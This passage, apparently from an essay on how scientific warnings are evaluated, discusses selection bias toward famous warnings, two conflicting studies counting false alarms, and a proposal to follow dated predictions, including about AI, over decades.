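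This makes two pieces of the advice harder to follow. A rule can't be tightened or loosened with the evidence until somebody decides what counts as evidence, and a warner who names a test in advance will persuade few critics who never accepted it. Warners would do well to design tests with people who disagree with them, even if the first results barely change anyone's views, as in the 2024 study.

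### The warnings nobody remembers

Lessons from famous warnings also suffer from a selection problem, because loud and quiet warnings may become famous for different reasons. Suppose scientists give 100 loud warnings and 100 quiet ones, and ten of each prove right. Every loud warning becomes famous at once, but a quiet one becomes famous only if it later proves right. A historian who studies the famous warnings will find that 10 per cent of the loud ones and 100 per cent of the quiet ones were right, and may conclude that scientists who warn quietly have better judgement, even though both groups were right equally often.

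The same problem affects any attempt to count how often warnings come true. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong (2011) chose 26 past alarms that they considered similar to the one about global warming, and judged all of them false. In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms and found only four clear cases in which governments had regulated a danger that was not real. Green and Armstrong were critics of climate policy, and the agency's report was a defence of acting on early warnings. The two studies used different cases and standards, so neither figure can be used to estimate how likely the next warning is to be right.

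Some of the missing cases would make warners look better. When an engineer quietly persuades a company to fix a fault, there is no disaster and often no public record. People also soon forget most predictions of doom that come to nothing, and counting those would make warners look worse. Nuclear winter, recombinant DNA and the ozone layer are also unusual because in each case eminent scientists got the attention of governments within a few years, so they offer little guidance on what happens to a warning from someone unknown.

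A fairer test would start with a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out, and follow all of them for decades. The many dated predictions about AI now on record would be a good start, provided the list also includes reassurances.
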